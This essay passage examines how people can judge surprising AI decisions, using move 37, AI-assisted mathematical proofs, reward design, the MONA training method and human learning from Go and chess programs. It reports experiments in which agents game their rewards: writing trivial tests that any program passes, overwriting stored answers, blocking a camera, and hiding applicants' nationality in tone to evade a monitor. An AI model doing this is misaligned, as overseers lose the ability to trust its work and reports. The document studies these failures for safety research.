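Some experts had also underestimated AI. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that current models could solve problems at roughly the level of a math contest. By May he was calling the unit-distance result the first autonomous AI result that he found interesting in itself. This mistake is more like the forecasts before the match that Lee would win easily than like the reaction to move 37.

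Fewer people were surprised two months later, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1939, a certain kind of function built from polynomials can always be run in reverse. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who said this was "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect an AI to manage. There are too many polynomials for people to go through, but machines can try far more of them.

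### Whose idea was it?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that the agents reached their proposed solution in 88 hours and asks how much of it was theirs, given earlier human research. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results the same day. Buckmaster told Fortune (2026) that he and Alpöge started from an approach pioneered by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, worked on it slowly for most of a year, and then advanced quickly with help from several AI models. By his account, people found the promising approach and the models helped them complete the work.

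The largest claim so far came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, in 1859. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace that technique, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it far outpaced him near the end.

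Mathematicians had hoped for a proof for more than 160 years, so they had no reason to object to the conclusion. They complained that the proof explained too little. Maksym Radziwill, also at New York University, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's four-page summary contained "nonsensical statements" and that the proof did not answer the question "why?". But he accepted that a proof is valid if its symbols follow the rules. Move 37 at first looked wrong to people who later admired it, whereas this proof passed its checks almost at once and its own author does not yet understand all of it.

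OpenAI's October 2026 collection is too varied to judge as a whole. It contains 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an unreleased model. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Because of this selection, the collection is a poor guide to how often the model is right. Many of the manuscripts came with formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The collection might still contain a real parallel to move 37, but to show that, someone would have to find an expert who had seen one of the ideas beforehand and rejected it.

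### When the machine agrees with the experts

Hassabis's other example from science is almost the reverse of move 37. DeepMind's AI co-scientist, in which several agents debate hypotheses, read decades of literature on how microbes stop responding to drugs, known as antimicrobial resistance. In a test at Imperial College London, it reached the same hypothesis that researchers there had already spent years developing and confirming by experiment.

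The match is good evidence that the system can propose a sensible hypothesis. But the researchers had already thought of the hypothesis and believed it, so they could hardly have rejected it. If the system had proposed an idea they considered absurd, that idea would have failed the same test even if it were true.

The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas and writes whole papers about them, also proposed an idea months before human researchers independently published essentially the same one. Its paper suggested studying a sudden improvement that sometimes occurs late in the training of neural networks by measuring how far the network can be compressed. Dharna and colleagues describe the human work as deeper and better executed. The system had written hundreds of papers in a week, so one match is weak evidence of the quality of the rest.

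### The cases side by side

| Case | Did experts reject the proposal first? | Did a check uphold it? | Was the idea new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Some did | Yes, though other moves were about as good | Mostly |
| Entanglement-swapping design | Yes, Krenn | Yes, by analysis and then in the laboratory | New design, known ingredients |
| MELVIN's ten-dimensional state | Yes, Krenn | Yes, by theory; later experiments used related designs | New use of a technique from 1991 |
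| LIGO design | Adhikari says he would have | By calculation | Old theory that nobody had tried |
| Tokamak controller | Engineers avoided using those coils | It worked but strained the reactor | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | No sign of it | Yes, by algebra | Yes, according to DeepMind |
| Co-scientist's hypothesis | No, they already held it | Yes, by the researchers' own experiments | No, the researchers had it first |
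| Unit-distance result | No, but most believed the opposite conclusion | Yes, and Sawin extended it | New result, existing tools |
| Riemann hypothesis | No sign of it | Yes, by computer | Builds on Stepanov's proof |

Only the entanglement-swapping design does well in all three columns, though MELVIN's state does too if the last column is read generously. Both come from the same physicist's work, and neither is nearly as famous as the mathematical results.

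The mathematical results are still important, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would matter far more than a simpler way to entangle photons. But when experts fail to solve a problem, we learn only about the limits of their search. To decide whether an overseer should trust an objection to a machine's plan, we need evidence about the limits of expert judgement, which comes only from cases where experts rejected a correct solution.

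Another, less encouraging reason that rejected results are scarce is that a machine's proposal disappears when an expert dismisses it and nobody checks it. We know that the designs that looked wrong were right only because Krenn's team investigated them.

### How the checking differs

The Riemann proof shows how strong a check can be in mathematics. Alpöge published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read.

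The checkers first compiled the files, which rules out obvious gaps in the logic. Lean itself might contain a bug, so they repeated the check with independently written programs. They also had to make sure that the proof used no extra assumptions and did not redefine a symbol in a way that made the theorem trivially true. Even a flawless proof may establish the wrong statement, because Lean checks that the argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim is the famous problem. The checkers therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

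According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof of the classical hypothesis on 21 November, one day after it appeared. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

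A human proof that appeared on the same day took longer to check. Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, had written 940 pages on a more general form of the hypothesis, and a colleague had been examining them closely for months. Many number theorists withheld judgement, partly because an earlier attempt of his had failed. Like the commentators on move 37, they had to consider the source's record when judging an argument they had not fully checked. Judging a complete Lean proof doesn't require estimating how often Claude makes mistakes.

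Such proofs used to take a lot of human labour. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to put the prime number theorem, a much older result about the same numbers, into Lean. Its leaders mapped every statement the proof needed, and volunteers with a few spare hours at the weekend worked through them.

An algorithm is also easy to check, because anyone can run it and compare the answers. But the program being tested may interfere with the test. During FunSearch's development, one candidate program found where the computer's memory held the correct answer and changed it to something easier to match. This is called reward hacking, and a careless team could have announced the result as a discovery.

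In physics, a calculation can show that a design agrees with theory, but the equipment may not behave as the theory assumes. The swapping design fitted in a laboratory, so another team could build it. But LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection, and nobody will rebuild it just to test a strange idea, so physicists have to rely on calculations and smaller tests for much longer.

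Biology is harder still because researchers usually cannot calculate from known laws what a microbe will do, so they have to run experiments, which can take years. DeepMind could quickly confirm the co-scientist's hypothesis only because the Imperial researchers had already done that work. For a hypothesis that no one had tested, an expert's opinion would decide whether anyone spent years testing it. A wrong rejection could go unnoticed indefinitely, so AI may already have suggested a move 37 in biology that someone declined to pursue.

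### Inventing the game

Hassabis reserves the term "true original invention" for something like creating Go itself. The results of 2026 do not meet that standard, because AI produced them within fields that people had created. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls OpenAI's mathematical results a real achievement but points out that people supplied both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. First Proof's creators, whose test is discussed in a February research roundup from Anthropic (2026), say that most modern research consists of working out what the question is, and that a benchmark of well-specified problems does not measure this.

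Krenn's work complicates the distinction. His team published the principle behind MELVIN's ten-dimensional state as a new theoretical idea, and he says that none of the co-authors invented it, because they had analysed the computer's output. But MELVIN had produced only an arrangement of crystals and mirrors, and the physicists recognised a general principle in it. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources ran 1, 1, 6, 6240, looked the sequence up and found it in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. People then used graph theory to make further discoveries. Eric Cavalcanti, a physicist at Griffith University in Australia, told Scientific American that such programs were still far from having truly new ideas, although he expected that they would one day.

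Hassabis's standard is also much harder to apply than a test of correctness. The AI Scientist already chooses its own questions, so machines can pose new ones, but it is hard to know whether those questions are any good. A computer could confirm in seconds that the rules of a new game were consistent, but people might have to play it for decades before anyone could say it was as deep as Go.

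## Would an AI trained on human approval have played move 37?

An AI trained on the commentators' first impressions would almost certainly not have played move 37. AlphaGo learned from the results of its games, so training could make it more likely to play a move that every professional disliked. A trainer who scored moves on sight would have taught it to avoid shoulder hits on the fifth line. That would have done AlphaGo very little harm in this game. But judging strategies this way rules out unfamiliar good ones along with many unfamiliar bad ones, so developers have to decide how many good strategies they will give up to avoid the bad ones.

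### Two odd actions with the same score

Outcome reward depends on what happens after an action, such as winning the game, while approval reward depends on how an overseer judges the action before anyone knows the result. The table gives invented figures for three actions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Action | Overseer's approval | Measured outcome | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional move | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
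| Move 37 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Exploit | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For the two Go moves, the measured outcome is the chance of winning, which is also what the designers want. The exploit comes from a different task, where the designers can measure only a stand-in for what they want. For example, a coding agent might find the answers to its tests and copy them into its program.

Approval reward favours the conventional move, which gets 0.9, over either odd action, which gets 0.1. In Go, outcome reward favours move 37, which is worth 0.52 against 0.50 for the conventional move, so the designers gain 0.02. If the other task also offers a conventional action worth 0.50, outcome reward leads to reward hacking, because it favours the exploit, which measures 0.90 but is worth only 0.10. The designers then lose 0.40 compared with the conventional action.

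The overseer cannot tell from these scores which odd action is the brilliant one, since both look bad and both measure well. Let *p* be the chance that such an action is an exploit. Accepting it gains 0.02 if it is good and loses 0.40 if it is an exploit, so accepting pays only when

*(1 − p) × 0.02 > p × 0.40*

That requires *p* to be below about 4.8%. If good surprises were worth 0.40 more than the conventional action, accepting surprises would be worthwhile whenever *p* was below 50%. Move 37 is a weak argument for accepting surprises, because other moves were about as good.

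In Go, *p* was practically zero, because the reward was "perfectly specified", as Farquhar and colleagues put it, and AlphaGo could not win with any move its designers would have called cheating. They note that winning is also fairly well defined in the video game StarCraft, but people may assume an unwritten limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. In conversation or general computer use, designers struggle to write down a reward that matches their intention at all. Go has had a small exception too. The first program trained to beat KataGo won on a scoring technicality that human players would have ignored.

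### Silver's case for learning from results

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, thinks developers now depend too much on human judgement. He argued this in *Is Human Data Enough?*, a podcast episode from April 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). His examples were AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which surpassed people through reinforcement learning. Later that year he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving an AI what humans already know leaves open "how it can learn for itself to solve problems" (Physics World, 2025).

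Silver makes this argument most fully in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay he wrote with Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an agent's action without seeing what it leads to. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment. For example, a person can give a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty, but not by scoring the recipe.

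They argue from history that an agent trained to match expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent that learns only to satisfy current experts could not do the same.

AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are a better example of this than move 37. Dharna and colleagues reprint Silver's recollection that the program, over 40 days of training, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. The program would probably have stopped at the human sequences if DeepMind had rewarded it for professional approval.

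All of this evidence comes from tasks with an exact test of success. The essay's example from mathematics, AlphaProof, also had such a test. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more while a formal proving system checked its work. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

They propose solving this with a reward that adapts to the user. If someone asks for help learning Spanish, a neural network might select exam results as the signal to maximise, then adjust that choice over time based on the user's satisfaction. They think people could often correct a bad reward this way, for example by showing concern before a paperclip-making agent had used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this does not guarantee alignment, that agents acting alone for long periods give people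 fewer chances to intervene, and that such agents may be harder to interpret.

But people can correct a reward only if they notice that something is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of repair patching. They say it also requires designers to be able to fix the reward without ruining the agent, and to switch the agent off and replace it, all before the agent causes serious harm. They think patching is usually reasonable today but expect it to fail as agents learn strategies that people cannot follow. User satisfaction has the same problem as other measurements, because an agent can raise it by pleasing the user instead of teaching any Spanish.

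One reply to the claim about a ceiling comes from David Lindner, one of Farquhar's co-authors. He told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it a great idea that he would never have had himself. An agent that learned from his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is. If he is right, the ceiling is what people can recognise as good, which is higher than what they can invent. The Dota 2 player who instantly understood OpenAI Five's play would have approved of a strategy he had never imagined. But an agent trained on approval still wouldn't learn strategies that experts reject even after seeing them, so Silver and Sutton's objection holds for those strategies.

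### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately accepted this ceiling when they proposed a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They posted the paper in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the total reward from that point to the end of the task:

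*reward now + reward at the next step + … + reward at the last step*

Training can therefore make an agent more likely to repeat an early action that earned no immediate reward, because the action led to a large reward later. This is how AlphaGo could learn moves whose benefit came a hundred moves later. In the same way, an agent can learn to tamper with a sensor early and collect the reward at the end.

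MONA scores each action by itself:

*immediate reward + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be*

The first term covers what the action achieves immediately, and in many tasks it is zero until the end. The second term is the overseer's approval. Later events don't affect an action's score, so training is short-sighted even though the overseer looks ahead. MONA keeps the foresight that comes from the reward, which a person has thought about, and removes the foresight that comes from optimisation, which nobody has to understand. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah draw this distinction in a blog post about the paper.

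Suppose an AI can cheat in two steps, where the first sets up the cheat and the second collects the reward. Ordinary training reinforces the first step because of the reward that follows. Under MONA, the first step earns only the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no reason for that step will probably score it below a more sensible action, even without realizing that it sets up a cheat.

Approval at every step would not be enough, because an agent that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning still has a reason to act now in ways that will win it undeserved approval later. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore gave both methods identical rewards and changed only whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

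### An agent that writes its own tests

In the most instructive of those experiments, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a short programming problem in ordinary English. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The set-up imitates situations where people rely partly on an AI to check its own work.

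A separate, fixed copy of the model rated the tests. A test got one point if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and nothing otherwise. The rater was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the problem well. The agent could therefore get full points for correct tests that were so easy that almost any program would pass them.

Some made-up scores show why the two training methods should diverge. In the experiment, the reward for tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for code. Say the rater gives thorough tests 0.95 and trivial ones 0.85, and the agent's program passes seven of the ten thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the penalty for length:

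| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| Trivial | 0.085 | 1.00 | 1.085 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares total rewards, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step by comparing only the rewards for the tests, so it favours thorough ones.

The agents behaved in the same way. The researchers kept 500 of their 1,149 problems for evaluation and trained each method ten times from different random starting points. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code than at the start, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the words in a sentence, its tests used only single words and an empty string, whereas the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences.

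By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned whatever list it received, so it passed every test without sorting anything. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant answer.

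Ordinary training earned a higher measured reward than MONA, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. Anyone who compared the two by measured reward would have chosen the agent that wrote worse programs, just as ranking by outcome reward would have selected the exploit in the first table.

The experiment is somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to tell it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an "incorrect solution" so that training could improve it. They think this subtly affected what the agent explored. They also designed their tasks to make cheating likely and easy to see. In another environment, two agents could have colluded in auctions, but they never settled on collusion under ordinary training, so the researchers could not test whether MONA prevents it.

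Filan's more basic objection was that trivial tests are correct, so a rater who cared only about correctness would give them full marks. Training with MONA would then not favour thorough tests, and the agent might write trivial ones simply because they are short. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured more comprehensive tests without being told to, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks this makes the rater more realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But it means MONA only removes the reward for preparing a cheat. Either the overseer's preferences or the agent's existing habits have to make the honest action more attractive.

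### When approval depends on results

The overseer may base the forecast on months of research, another AI's opinion, the agent's own explanation of why the action is useful, or almost anything else except what actually happens after the action.

An agent summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. They did not want the agent to use nationality, so a monitor penalised any summary that alluded to it.

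Ordinary training produced an agent that rarely triggered the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. When two applicants differed only in being English or Welsh, it described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully, and later used that tone as a cue to reject the applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 70%, the best possible without nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not affect its performance.

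The researchers then replaced the monitor's approval with a trial run. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the result of that decision served as the summary's approval. The agent still trained one step at a time, but it soon started hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries again. Approval now depended on results, so a summary could be approved because it worked, even when no overseer understood why.

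A Go overseer could make the same mistake by having a strong program play out the game after each move and approving the moves that led to wins. An AI trained on that approval might well find move 37, but it would in effect be learning from outcomes again.

### Could a careful overseer have approved the move?

Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. Every move in Go except the last has an immediate reward of zero, so the score of any earlier move is just its approval. In the first table, the conventional move scores 0.9 and move 37 scores 0.1.

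Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was less sure. He pointed out that Lee did not laugh when he returned to the board, and that the commentators seemed to follow the move fairly well after looking at it. He thought a strong amateur would have rated it poorly but a leading professional in 2016 might have rated it highly. He considered certain opening moves found by AI better examples, since they look wrong until someone plays out about ten more moves. Lindner accepted that a team of experts debating move 37 might have approved of it, but he still expected some exceptionally good moves to be impossible to learn from human approval.

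A standard result in reinforcement learning supports his view that an agent can become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval of each move is an expert's estimate of the chance of winning if the expert played the rest of the game. An agent that always picks the move with the highest estimate will play at least as well as the expert, provided the estimates are accurate. It improves on the expert wherever the expert would have played a move with a lower estimate. If the estimates instead assumed perfect play from then on, the agent would play perfectly. How well an agent trained with MONA can play therefore depends on the quality of the estimates.

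To be sure of ranking move 37 correctly when the win probabilities are 0.50 and 0.52, an overseer has to forecast each move's probability to within about a percentage point. Strong programs' estimates differ by more than that on ordinary opening moves in the same game. So even a panel that spent days on the position and dropped its objection to the fifth line would have had little basis for choosing move 37 over the alternatives. If an AI trained on the panel's approval had played the move, it would have been by luck.

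Missing move 37 alone would hardly have mattered, but a program that missed a two-point improvement at every turn would soon fall behind one that didn't, because the losses add up over a game. Approval training makes a program weaker by causing it to miss many small improvements that the overseer cannot see, and a single famous move gives little idea of how much weaker.

Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program about as strong as a good amateur, and measuring how far the new program surpassed its overseer. Filan thought a graduate student could do it. Lindner liked the idea and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo already exist. The core team has since moved on to other work and would like others to try MONA on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to cheat at.

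### What MONA gives up and what it leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA's main drawback is that it prevents an agent from learning excellent strategies its overseer cannot understand, along with harmful ones. They think the trade is worthwhile for systems far more capable than people, where a harmful surprise could do serious damage.

Developers can choose a point in between by having training account for a few steps ahead. The team tried this in a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the agent can get double the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. With a short horizon and a poor overseer, the agent often failed to do the job. With a longer horizon it became more competent, and with a still longer one it learned to block the camera. In a real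 task, nobody would know in advance how long the horizon could be before the agent learned to cheat.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that fit into a single step. An agent can flatter its overseer in one reply, for example. In the programming task, agents sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. They argue that single-step cheats are easier to spot and usually do less harm, but this holds only if the steps are small. If an agent can carry out a whole business plan in one step, the overseer must again judge something too large to follow.

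A subtler problem arises when an overseer can foresee that a plan will succeed, but not how. Filan imagined an AI that sets up a company. The overseer correctly predicts large profits and approves, without seeing that they will come from something shady. Filan concluded that the danger comes from this partial foresight, since an overseer who foresaw nothing would have no special reason to approve and one who foresaw everything would object. Lindner agreed but thought such cases uncommon. Prediction markets may be especially prone to them, since traders earn money for forecasting a good result whether or not the means are acceptable.

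Finally, removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent might also have acquired its own goals from another part of its training, and choose actions that commit it to those goals later. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable worry, though not an inevitable outcome.

### Is it needed yet?

In January 2025 the team advised developers not to use MONA on current systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring would catch most cheating. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare, disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all. They warn that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that the monitor misses survives. The loan experiment is weaker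 evidence for this than it looks. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

In early 2025, in the discussion under the blog post, a member of the team gave another reason to wait: "Currently there isn't much serious reward hacking going on at all". In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR got 11.3 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

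The second figure is more than 23 times the first, for the same model on the same tasks. METR did not regard these results as robust, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so 270 hours is not a reliable measure of the model's ability. But the gap shows how much a score can depend on whether an unexpected solution counts as clever or as cheating. That question hardly arises in Go, because a win counts however unexpected the moves were.

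MONA would help only with cheats that take several steps to set up, so the result does not show that developers should switch to it. METR could calculate both figures only because it had identified the cheating, and any cheating it missed would have counted as success in both.

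## How can people judge decisions they do not understand?

An AI trained with MONA would seldom learn moves like move 37, so its overseer would seldom have to judge them. Developers who want such moves have to help the overseer judge them. The overseer can study the AI's decisions until they make sense, ask for an explanation, or use a second AI to help check them. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from games, where a strong program can grade the overseer's judgments.

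### What Go players learned

The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo and other superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) report this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, which examines 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's own choice, much as an analyst would check move 37.

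Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers looked for the first move that produced a sequence not found in any previous game. After the programs appeared, that move started to come earlier in the game, although it should come later as more games are recorded.

Before 2016, the move that left the known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality scale than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, so the difference shrank to about 0.09.

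Shin and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that players improved only by memorising KataGo's moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of those moves rose too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although by move 21, 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game. Players also got better at replying when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

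People also copied the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program like AlphaGo Zero.

The timing suggests that players learned from using AI programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of players' decisions stayed about the same until a free program of this type came out in early 2017. It then improved by over half a percentage point within a year, and by about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. The article also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

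Professionals could study move 37 from the day AlphaGo played it, but if Choi and colleagues are right, they learned little from seeing the machine's decisions until they could also test their own ideas on a program. KataGo's main developer likewise guesses that quick, consistent feedback on mistakes has helped people more than any new strategy. In a recollection reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that Go players now consider a move like move 37 reasonable. If so, the developer's guess implies that this change came mostly from practice with strong programs, which changes players' intuition without necessarily giving them reasons they can state.

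One weakness of this evidence is that KataGo grades the players' moves, so a professional who picked up its mistaken preferences along with its good ones would score higher for both. Most of the improvement is probably real, because KataGo plays better than any human, but this method could not reveal a blind spot that players had learned from the program.

People can also change how they play without becoming better judges. An average amateur who discussed move 37 online said that players at that level had almost stopped using some corner sequences. Playing these sequences would not lose them the game, the amateur said, but they had heard that the sequences were bad and lacked the skill to see why.

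### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that only a machine used and teach them to people. They call move 37 a prominent example of such knowledge, but their experiment was in chess.

AlphaZero's network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and collected positions where it seemed to guide AlphaZero's plan.

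They kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero did not already know it but could learn it from examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them clearly better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, but no labels or explanations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

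Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while the one with the best starting score went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour mattered because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king. White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

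These players could appreciate unfamiliar ideas once they had seen the moves that followed, which is encouraging for people who must judge a machine's decisions. But Schut and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept. Four people is a small sample, and the lesson may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles would help separate this effect from real learning. The test also counted answers as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, so it measured agreement with the machine.

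The researchers had also excluded every concept that the weaker program could not learn. The grandmasters therefore never saw the ideas that might have been hardest to teach, and the experiment does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

### Learning the idea without copying the play

In 2017, the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker. Noam Brown, who led its development, describes the match in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint. With $100 in the pot, a professional would usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 when feeling adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

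Such a bet is called an overbet. An opponent who calls a $100 bet risks $100 to win $200, so calling is profitable if it wins more than a third of the time. Calling a $10,000 bet to win $10,100 is profitable only if it wins almost half the time. Brown saw experts with the second-best possible hand sit for five minutes, unable to decide whether Libratus had the best one or was bluffing.

Strong poker players had long ignored overbets because bad players bet everything for no reason. Go professionals had a similar difficulty with move 37, which looked like an ordinary mistake. But the poker players had better evidence. At the end of each day, the researchers gave them a record of every hand Libratus had held, including those it would normally have kept secret, so they could look for a pattern over many bets instead of judging each one by whether it won.

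They still lost, but left saying that they would overbet more. Brown says the tactic has since become much more popular in high-stakes games, but works only in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. So the professionals had to learn when to make such bets as well as how large to make them.

An expert may also understand a strategy, believe that it works and still decline to use it. Markus Zijlstra plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players control European powers before the First World War. He helped develop one of Meta's Diplomacy programs and played against another, Diplodocus, in a version of the game that forbids messages. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. The fleets were little use for defending Germany, so the plan would fail if France invaded, but most French players left Germany alone because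 its fleets did not threaten them.

Zijlstra found the strategy extremely effective. He now pushes for areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia, and tries to ally with France when he plays Germany. He suspects that playing the full opening would improve his average result, but he doesn't play it. He calls it "uncomfortably committal" and would hate to throw away a game in which he would otherwise have done well.

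More explanation would not remove this disagreement, because Diplodocus was trained to do well on average, while Zijlstra also cares about doing consistently well. An overseer who rejects a machine's plan may be misjudging it, or may understand it well and have a different goal. In the second case, a higher average score doesn't show that the overseer is wrong.

### Can anyone put move 37 into words?

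Studying a system takes months or years, so an overseer would prefer to ask it for reasons. The forum member who offered money for an explanation of move 37 expected understanding to grow fairly smoothly with effort, even in difficult subjects. Becoming an expert in quantum computing is hard, but a 30-minute video can give a beginner a vague and probably flawed idea of one of its algorithms. The forum member hoped that people could understand any useful machine strategy in the same way, given enough time.

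KataGo's main developer doubted that this would work for move 37, because the move depends so much on intuition. KataGo's network already favours the move before any search, so there may be no hidden calculation to report. A verbal explanation might end the listener's questions without giving the real reason. Another Go player in the discussion argued that everyone who explains the move is making up a story afterwards, which the next stronger program will overturn.

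The two sides agree more than they seem to. The forum member wanted to look at similar boards and say where such a move would work. The developer thinks people can learn to do this through practice, though probably not from a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues taught their grandmasters entirely through examples, then gave them much the same kind of test, using new positions. But someone who has to judge a decision within minutes has no time to practise.

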